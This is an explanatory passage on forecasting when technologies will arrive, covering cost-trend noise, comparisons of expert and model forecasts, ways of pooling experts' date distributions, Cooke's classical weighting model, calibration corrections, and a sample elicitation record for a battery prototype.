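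Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting nuclear costs at the start of that record couldn't have known to leave them out. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various data sets made little difference to the basic results, but the errors they measured still come only from technologies that turned out to improve.

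For example, the paper forecasts the price of solar modules from 2013 onwards, with *g* at 0.10 and *K* at 0.15. The trend points to a fall from 82 cents a watt to about 15 cents in 2030, with about a 5% probability that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

### From cost errors to date errors

A planner usually wants to know when the cost will reach a target. Let *D* be the required fall in log cost, which for a fourfold fall is ln 4, or 1.39. If *g* is known and the shocks are independent, the waiting time until the cost first reaches the target has

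mean = D/g and standard deviation = (K/g) × √(D/g).

At 0.1 log points a year, a fourfold fall takes about 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 years if *K* is 0.1 and 11 years if *K* is 0.3. So two technologies can have the same expected date and rate of improvement even if one date is three times as uncertain as the other.

The table applies these formulas to four technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates. The estimates have only two decimal places, so the results for the slow technologies are rough.

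| Technology | g | K | Mean wait for a fourfold fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 14 years | 5.6 years |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 69 years | 8 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69 years | 33 years |

Transistor costs are twelve times as noisy as milk costs, but the date of a fourfold fall is much easier to predict for transistors, because their costs fall that far before the noise has built up. How predictable a date is depends on the noise relative to the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies tend to have the largest *K*, so a large *K* alone is a poor guide to how predictable a date is.

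With *g* and *K* both at 0.1, the model's 10%, 50% and 90% points are 9.5, 13.4 and 18.8 years away. A's are nearly the same, at 10, 14 and 20 years from 2026. Raising *K* to 0.3 moves the model's points to 4.3, 10.5 and 27.5 years. The first is close to B's 10% point of four years, but B's 90% point is 49 years away. Noise of this size can't produce such a late date, so B must also have doubts about the trend.

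The median falls from 13.4 to 10.5 years when *K* rises, although the mean wait stays the same. A run of lucky shocks can push a noisy cost below the target early, and the formula counts the first crossing even if the cost climbs back. A planner who needs a lasting reduction would need to define the event as the cost staying below the target.

Nobody knows the trend exactly. Suppose the last five changes average a fall of 0.1 and *K* is 0.3. If nothing else is known about the technology, the chance that the true trend is flat or rising is roughly 23%, and the target may then never be reached. If *K* is 0.1, that chance is about 1%. When the cost record is short and noisy, it is therefore uncertain whether the event will happen, as well as when.

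### Experts against trend lines

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with forecasts from models of this kind. They had both past expert elicitations and observed 2019 costs for six energy technologies. They built the model forecasts from the data available in various earlier years, extrapolating costs either over time, as Farmer and Lafond do, or with cumulative production, a relationship known as Wright's law.

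The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030 for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. This fits the earlier reviews that Savage and colleagues describe, in which outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges too often.

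Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a change across the whole energy sector, caused by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies are not six independent tests, and a trend fitted to the years before the change could not have predicted it. Experts could in principle have foreseen the policies, but they mostly didn't, or didn't expect them to matter so much.

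Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Vested interests may have contributed, and Farmer and Lafond cite them as one reason for wanting a benchmark that doesn't depend on opinion.

### What revisions can reveal

For an event that hasn't happened, the only record may be how the forecasts have changed. For example, Ord cites Metaculus forecasts in which the predicted wait for AGI has shrunk. Sarma and colleagues report the same shift even in versions of the question that require the AI to control robots. In early 2026, they reported that prediction markets and models based on computing power both gave central estimates in the 2030s.

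A median can move later because time passes without the event. Suppose 2036 arrives, the prototype doesn't exist, and A and B have learned nothing else. A had given a 10% chance of the prototype arriving by then, and A's median moves later by less than a year. B had given 34%, and B's median moves from 2040 to 2055. B's wide distribution already implied this revision if the early dates passed without the event, so B hasn't changed their mind or made a mistake.

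The AI medians moved the other way, so the passage of time can't explain the change. Forecasters must have reacted to something, or different people joined in, or people came to read the question differently. We can't tell which from a single published median. To find out, the site would need to follow the same forecasters and ask what changed their minds.

The probability for a fixed year is more informative than the median, because an honest forecaster can't expect it to rise or fall on average. The variance formula for the 2028 materials test also implies a limit on how much it should move. From first forecast to final outcome, the squared changes in a probability that starts at *p* should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If the forecast swings between 40% and 60% every year for ten years, the squared changes already add up to 0.40, and the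 event is still about as uncertain as it was at the start. One question can exceed the limit by chance, but movement like that across many questions shows that forecasters are reacting to noise.

The test doesn't show which forecasters are right, since one who never looks at the news will easily pass its first part. A large change in a forecast also doesn't show that the old forecast was badly calibrated. If the people who once expected AGI in 50 years also gave it a 10% chance within ten, an arrival in 2030 might fall well within their ranges.

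Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved in the same direction. This agreement adds some support, but less than three independent results would, because the people behind these forecasts have seen the same AI systems and read each other's work.

### Events with no history

All these measurements require historical data. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by Meng and colleagues, notes that expert judgment is often the only source for an emerging technology because nobody has collected data on it yet. So although the models outperform experts where the two can be compared, planners have to rely on experts mainly for technologies where no comparison is possible.

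Experts can instead be asked about something they judge better than costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who had experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each part needs customizing. They matched these ratings to the *experience rates* of existing technologies, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. However, all three technologies reached the market, so the test can't show how well the method works for technologies that never do.

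Borrowing a learning rate isn't enough either. *The structure of technological learning* finds that projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can differ materially even when they assume the same rate. The projections depend, for example, on whether experience in one region lowers costs in another. A young technology has little data to settle such questions.

Past data are harder to apply to a first working prototype, because it has no cost until it exists. A planner could use the forecast errors from earlier battery projects or from earlier machines of the same size, but the two might give very different spreads. Experts would have to decide which class the prototype belongs to, and a single outcome would hardly show whether they chose well.

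AGI also lacks resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, so short-run accuracy gave little guidance about which long-range estimates to trust.

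## Combining the measures into one forecast

A planner who can't tell which expert's long-range forecast to trust can still use several. The two simple ways to average date distributions can give results that are years apart.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

Suppose one expert's 80% interval for the prototype runs from 2030 to 2034 and another's runs from 2048 to 2052. The planner can average the experts' probabilities for each year, which gives a *linear pool*, or average their dates for each probability, which is called *quantile averaging*.

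The two experts' 10% dates, 2030 and 2048, average to 2039, and their 90% dates, 2034 and 2052, average to 2043. Quantile averaging therefore gives an 80% chance to 2039 to 2043, a period that neither expert considers more than 10% likely. The linear pool gives that period at most 10% and keeps separate peaks around 2032 and 2050. If both forecasts are bell curves, the pool's 80% interval runs from about 2031 to 2051.

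*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the variance of the averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' estimates are. If the second expert had said 2148 to 2152, the averaged interval would still be only four years wide.

The variance of a linear pool, by contrast, splits into spread and disagreement, as the AI panel's did. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends this to a large family of scoring rules and shows that disagreement also equals the amount by which the pool's score is better than the experts' average score. For example, pooling A's 10% and B's 34% for 2036 gives a Brier score 0.014 better than the average of their two scores, whether or not the prototype exists by then. The pool's score may still be worse than the better expert's.

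A and B have the same median, so the choice of method affects only the early and late dates of the combined forecast. Quantile averaging gives an early date of 2033, a median of 2040 and a late date of 2060.5, which is halfway between A's 2046 and B's 2075. The linear pool gives about 2031, 2040 and 2066, if we draw straight lines between the quantiles and assume that A is almost certain of the prototype by the 2060s. A planner who uses the 10% date would have to be ready about two years earlier with the linear pool than with quantile averaging.

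Quantile averaging also has a problem when experts think the event may never happen. An expert who sees more than a 10% chance of that has no 90% date to average, but does have a probability for every year, which can be averaged instead.

### When each average makes sense

Quantile averaging is easiest to defend when the differences between forecasts are noise. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that quantile averaging assumes the variation between models is sampling error and cancels it, while the linear pool preserves it. The gap between two analysts' dates may be sampling error if they fit the same model to different samples of old projects. But when two experts disagree about whether an electrolyte can work, the gap is part of the planner's uncertainty.

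Quantile averaging also suits forecasts that are already calibrated, which is why *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses it. Krüger proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. Suppose the electrolyte, the funding and luck independently move the prototype's date away from 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years. One expert already knows the electrolyte's effect and the other knows the funding's, so each gives a calibrated forecast with a variance of 50. Their linear pool has an average variance of 62.5, but the squared error of its mean averages only 37.5. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 50, which is closer to 37.5 but still too wide.

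Cooke accepts quantile averaging for interpolation. If one expert gives date distributions for a battery that survives 4,000 charging cycles and for one that survives 6,000, averaging the dates is a reasonable way to estimate when a 5,000-cycle battery will exist. A linear pool could be wider than either of the original forecasts.

With three or more experts, the planner can also take the median of their probabilities for each year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds the median better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But the median can hide a minority of experts who give early dates, while the mean would still reflect their forecasts.

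Tests of the two main methods, quantile averaging and the linear pool, conflict. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares them on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), cites another study in which quantile averaging did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. That could happen if one expert is usually too early and another too late, since the truth would then lie between their estimates.

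Cooke's own comparison covers 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered questions from their fields with known answers. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the averaged quantiles in 28 studies and the calibration of the equally weighted linear pool in only two. The same test rejected the calibration of about three quarters of the individual experts, so the pool's wider ranges probably compensated for their overconfidence. But on a score that measures both calibration and how narrow the ranges are, the two methods were almost equal on average, at 0.14 for averaged quantiles and 0.15 for the pool.

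*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) also describes the results as mixed and proposes a compromise between the two averages. The linear pool seems the safer default for development events, because experts tend to be overconfident and may really disagree.

The linear pool can also give a better single date. If four experts each have a median of 2040 and a fifth has a median of 2500, the medians average to 2132, but the pool's median stays much closer to 2040. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the median of their linear pool was quite close to the correct answer of 200. Over 570 predictions, the average of the medians typically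 missed by 1.46 times as much as the pool's median did.

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) points out that an average of experts' forecasts is not what any of them actually believes. The experts can instead discuss the question and agree on a distribution, but a senior or forceful member can dominate, and the pressure to agree can make the group overconfident. If the combined forecast has two peaks, a planner should first ask whether both experts mean the same thing by "working prototype". If they do, and they belong to different schools of thought, it may be better to show both forecasts than to combine them. Hanea and colleagues mention this option, although most decisions need a single distribution.

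### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Zarnowitz and Lambros found that disagreement between economists' forecasts generally understated how uncertain the individual economists were. Many surveys of experts publish only one date per expert, so analysts may treat the disagreement between those dates as the uncertainty.

Disagreement among experts can understate the uncertainty in their forecasts because experts share some of their errors. Suppose everyone on a panel relies on the same papers, and this gives their dates a shared error with a standard deviation of ten years. Each expert also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of three years. An individual date then has an error variance of 109, but the disagreement reflects only the 9 from the independent errors. Disagreement can still track changes in uncertainty if the variance of the shared error stays constant.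 For a new technology, that variance may change, because one discovery can make everyone's assumptions wrong at once.

The spread that experts report also has problems. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) studies the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which about 60 forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of inflation. The distance between their average forecast and the bank's 2% target explained about 70% of the variation in their average stated variance. The variance was flat when forecasts were below the target and rose steeply when they were above it.

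Vansteenberghe treats most of this rise as a mechanical effect of higher inflation and divides it out to find how imprecise the forecasters' beliefs are. The forecasters may have known less when inflation was high, in which case the correction removes real uncertainty. The study shows that spreads are hard to compare when the central forecasts differ, but it doesn't test whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty.

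Dates have a similar problem. A 45-year range means something different for B, whose median is 14 years away, than for someone whose median is 90 years away. An analyst with many forecasts could divide each spread by the usual spread for events that far away.

The choice of answer bins also affects measured uncertainty. The American survey of professional forecasters halved the width of its inflation bins in 2014, and Vansteenberghe shows that this produced a break in the data that a careless reader might attribute to the central bank's announcement of an inflation goal in 2012. A technology survey that changed its date bins between rounds could likewise create a false change in uncertainty.

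### Weighting experts by their record

A linear pool doesn't have to weight everyone equally. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on experts' ratings of themselves, their ratings of each other or their citations, and recommend using only past performance on similar tasks. Cooke's *classical model* is probably the most widely used method of this kind. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, describes the steps:

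1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% points for the questions of interest and for a set of *calibration questions*, often about ten. These come from the expert's own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon.
2. The three points divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a calibrated expert, these should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, using 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.
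3. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a background distribution that the analyst chooses. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's ranges.
4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. It is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, which the analyst chooses to give the weighted pool the best combined score.

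The table shows calibration scores for ten questions, assuming the hits fall evenly on both sides of the median and the misses fall evenly at both ends.

| True answers inside the ten 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.002 |

Suppose one expert has eight hits and another has four, but the second expert's ranges are half as wide, which gives about twice the information score. Without a cut-off, the second expert would get less than half a percent of the weight. The method penalises ranges that are too wide much less, because even extremely wide ranges that always contain the answer have a calibration score of 0.55. This partly explains why Cooke's test so rarely rejected the equally weighted pool. The information score penalises the extra width, but it changes much more slowly than the calibration score.

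Studies rarely have a second set of calibration questions for testing the weights, so Cooke and colleagues repeatedly set weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted pool in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.63 times as high. This gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted pool's average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, so a planner who cares most about a reliable 10% date might still prefer equal weights.

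The weights can also depend heavily on a few questions. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible training set of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets.

Experts do seem to differ in skill. To test whether differences in performance were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck were the only cause, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

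They also claim that the medians of weighted pools reduced prediction error by 65% compared with averaging the experts' medians. But the error from averaging was 1.65 times the error from the weighted pools, which is a reduction of 39%. They also appear to have tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them, which makes the weighted pools look more accurate than they are.

Cooke devised the classical model, so independent tests would be especially valuable. It is also unclear how well the results apply to development events, since an expert who gives good ranges for this year's battery tests may have no special insight into a prototype expected in 2040. The calibration questions take time to write, and the analyst must be able to explain the scoring. But the planner can use them to check the pool even if the experts end up with equal weights.

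### Correcting ranges with past hit rates

If an expert's 80% ranges have contained the true value only 60% of the time, the simplest correction is to call the next one a 60% range. A planner who needs a 10% date has to widen the range instead. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the center and the middle 60% extends 0.84, so the widening factor, *k*, is 1.28 / 0.84, or 1.52.

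Stretching B's range by this factor in years would move the 10% date from 2030 to about 2025, which is before the interview. It works better to stretch the waiting times proportionally:

new wait = median wait × (old wait / median wait)^k.

B's waits of 4, 14 and 49 years then become about 2, 14 and 94 years, giving dates of 2028, 2040 and 2120. A's waits of 10, 14 and 20 years become about 8, 14 and 24 years, giving a range of 2034 to 2050. If an expert's past misses were nearly all on the late side, the planner should extend only the late end.

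One expert's record is usually too short to give a precise factor. With 12 hits in 20 forecasts, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, and the right factor from 1.0 to 2.7. A whole panel's record gives a steadier estimate, as long as the panel's errors don't all come from the same few surprises. The questions in the record must also resemble the one being forecast. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* notes that researchers may unconsciously pick quiz questions with surprising answers, which would make people look more overconfident than they are.

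If the planner uses a linear pool, correcting the pool is better than correcting each expert. In the example with the electrolyte and the funding, suppose both experts' ranges are only 78% as wide as they should be. The pool's average variance is then about 43, fairly close to the correct 37.5. Correcting the experts first would raise it to 62.5. To correct the pool, the planner can pool the experts' answers to the calibration questions, measure the pool's own hit rate and widen or narrow the pool to match. The arithmetic is sound, but the method still needs testing on forecasts of development events.

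### What a predictability rating should change

B might say the prototype's date is very hard to predict. The table lists what a planner could do with that rating.

| Possible use | Evidence so far | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the pooled distribution | The studies above don't link experts' ratings to later errors in their dates | Leave the width alone |
| Change the weight on a statistical model | Models beat experts on energy costs, but the test didn't use ratings | Judge the model by its data and past errors |
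| Decide when to ask again | The logic is sound if B can name the evidence and when it is due, but nobody seems to have tested it on date forecasts | Ask again when the evidence arrives |
| Change B's weight in the pool | Hanea and colleagues advise against weights based on self-ratings | Use past performance or equal weights |

The distribution may not need widening for a low predictability rating, because B's 45-year range should already include whatever makes the date unpredictable. A rating should affect the width only if it predicts errors that the stated ranges miss. Suppose researchers found that experts' 80% ranges contained 75% of the outcomes for events they rated predictable and 55% for events they rated unpredictable. The planner could then widen the ranges by factors of 1.1 and 1.7, respectively. If the hit rates were the same for both groups, the rating should not affect the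 width.

A statistical model's weight should depend mainly on how long a period its data cover and how noisy they are. Experts can still help by saying whether the past is a good guide. If B explains that the new electrolyte has little in common with earlier batteries, that is a reason to distrust the old trend, but a rating of "unpredictable" without an explanation is not.

The most practical use of these measures is deciding when to interview B again. If a materials test is due in 2028, asking B again in 2027 will probably add little. If B thinks the timing depends only on unforeseeable luck, frequent interviews are a waste of time, and the analyst can update B's probabilities as the years pass without a prototype. An occasional check is still worthwhile in case something unexpected has happened.

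An analyst who combines these measures can easily count the same doubt several times. B may worry that the funding will run out, and therefore give a late 90% date, report low confidence and call the event unpredictable. The worry might also explain why B disagrees with A. If the analyst widened B's range by a factor of 1.5 on a log scale for the low confidence, again for the unpredictability and again for the disagreement, waits of 4 and 49 years would become less than three months and about 960 years.

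Weights can cause the same problem. One version of the classical model sets separate weights for each question, so B's wide range would already lower B's influence on this forecast. Reducing B's weight again because B reported low confidence would penalise B twice for being honest about the same uncertainty.

### A record for one event

The form below records a 5% chance that the prototype never exists. B's dates already account for this, so the 10% left after 2075 consists of 5% for a later date and 5% for "never". A planner who multiplied B's probabilities by 95% would count "never" twice and wrongly lower the chance for 2040 from 50% to 47.5%. Apart from the three dates, the answers are made up to show how the form works.

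| Item | Expert B's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event and resolution criteria | An independent laboratory reports that a complete prototype works and that its battery cell has survived 5,000 charging cycles. The event's date is the date of the report. |
| Chance of "never" | 5%, already included in the dates below |
| Three quantiles | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Confidence and its grounds | Low. B relies on how long similar machines took and has no test records for this one. B thinks a reasonable colleague could choose a median anywhere from 2034 to 2055. |
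| Predictability rating | 5 out of 7 for knowable and 4 out of 7 for random. These ratings don't change the dates. |
| Evidence that would move the estimate | The materials test due in 2028, which B thinks is equally likely to end in a pass or a failure. A pass would raise the chance for 2040 to 80%, and a failure would lower it to 20%. Ask B again when the result arrives. |
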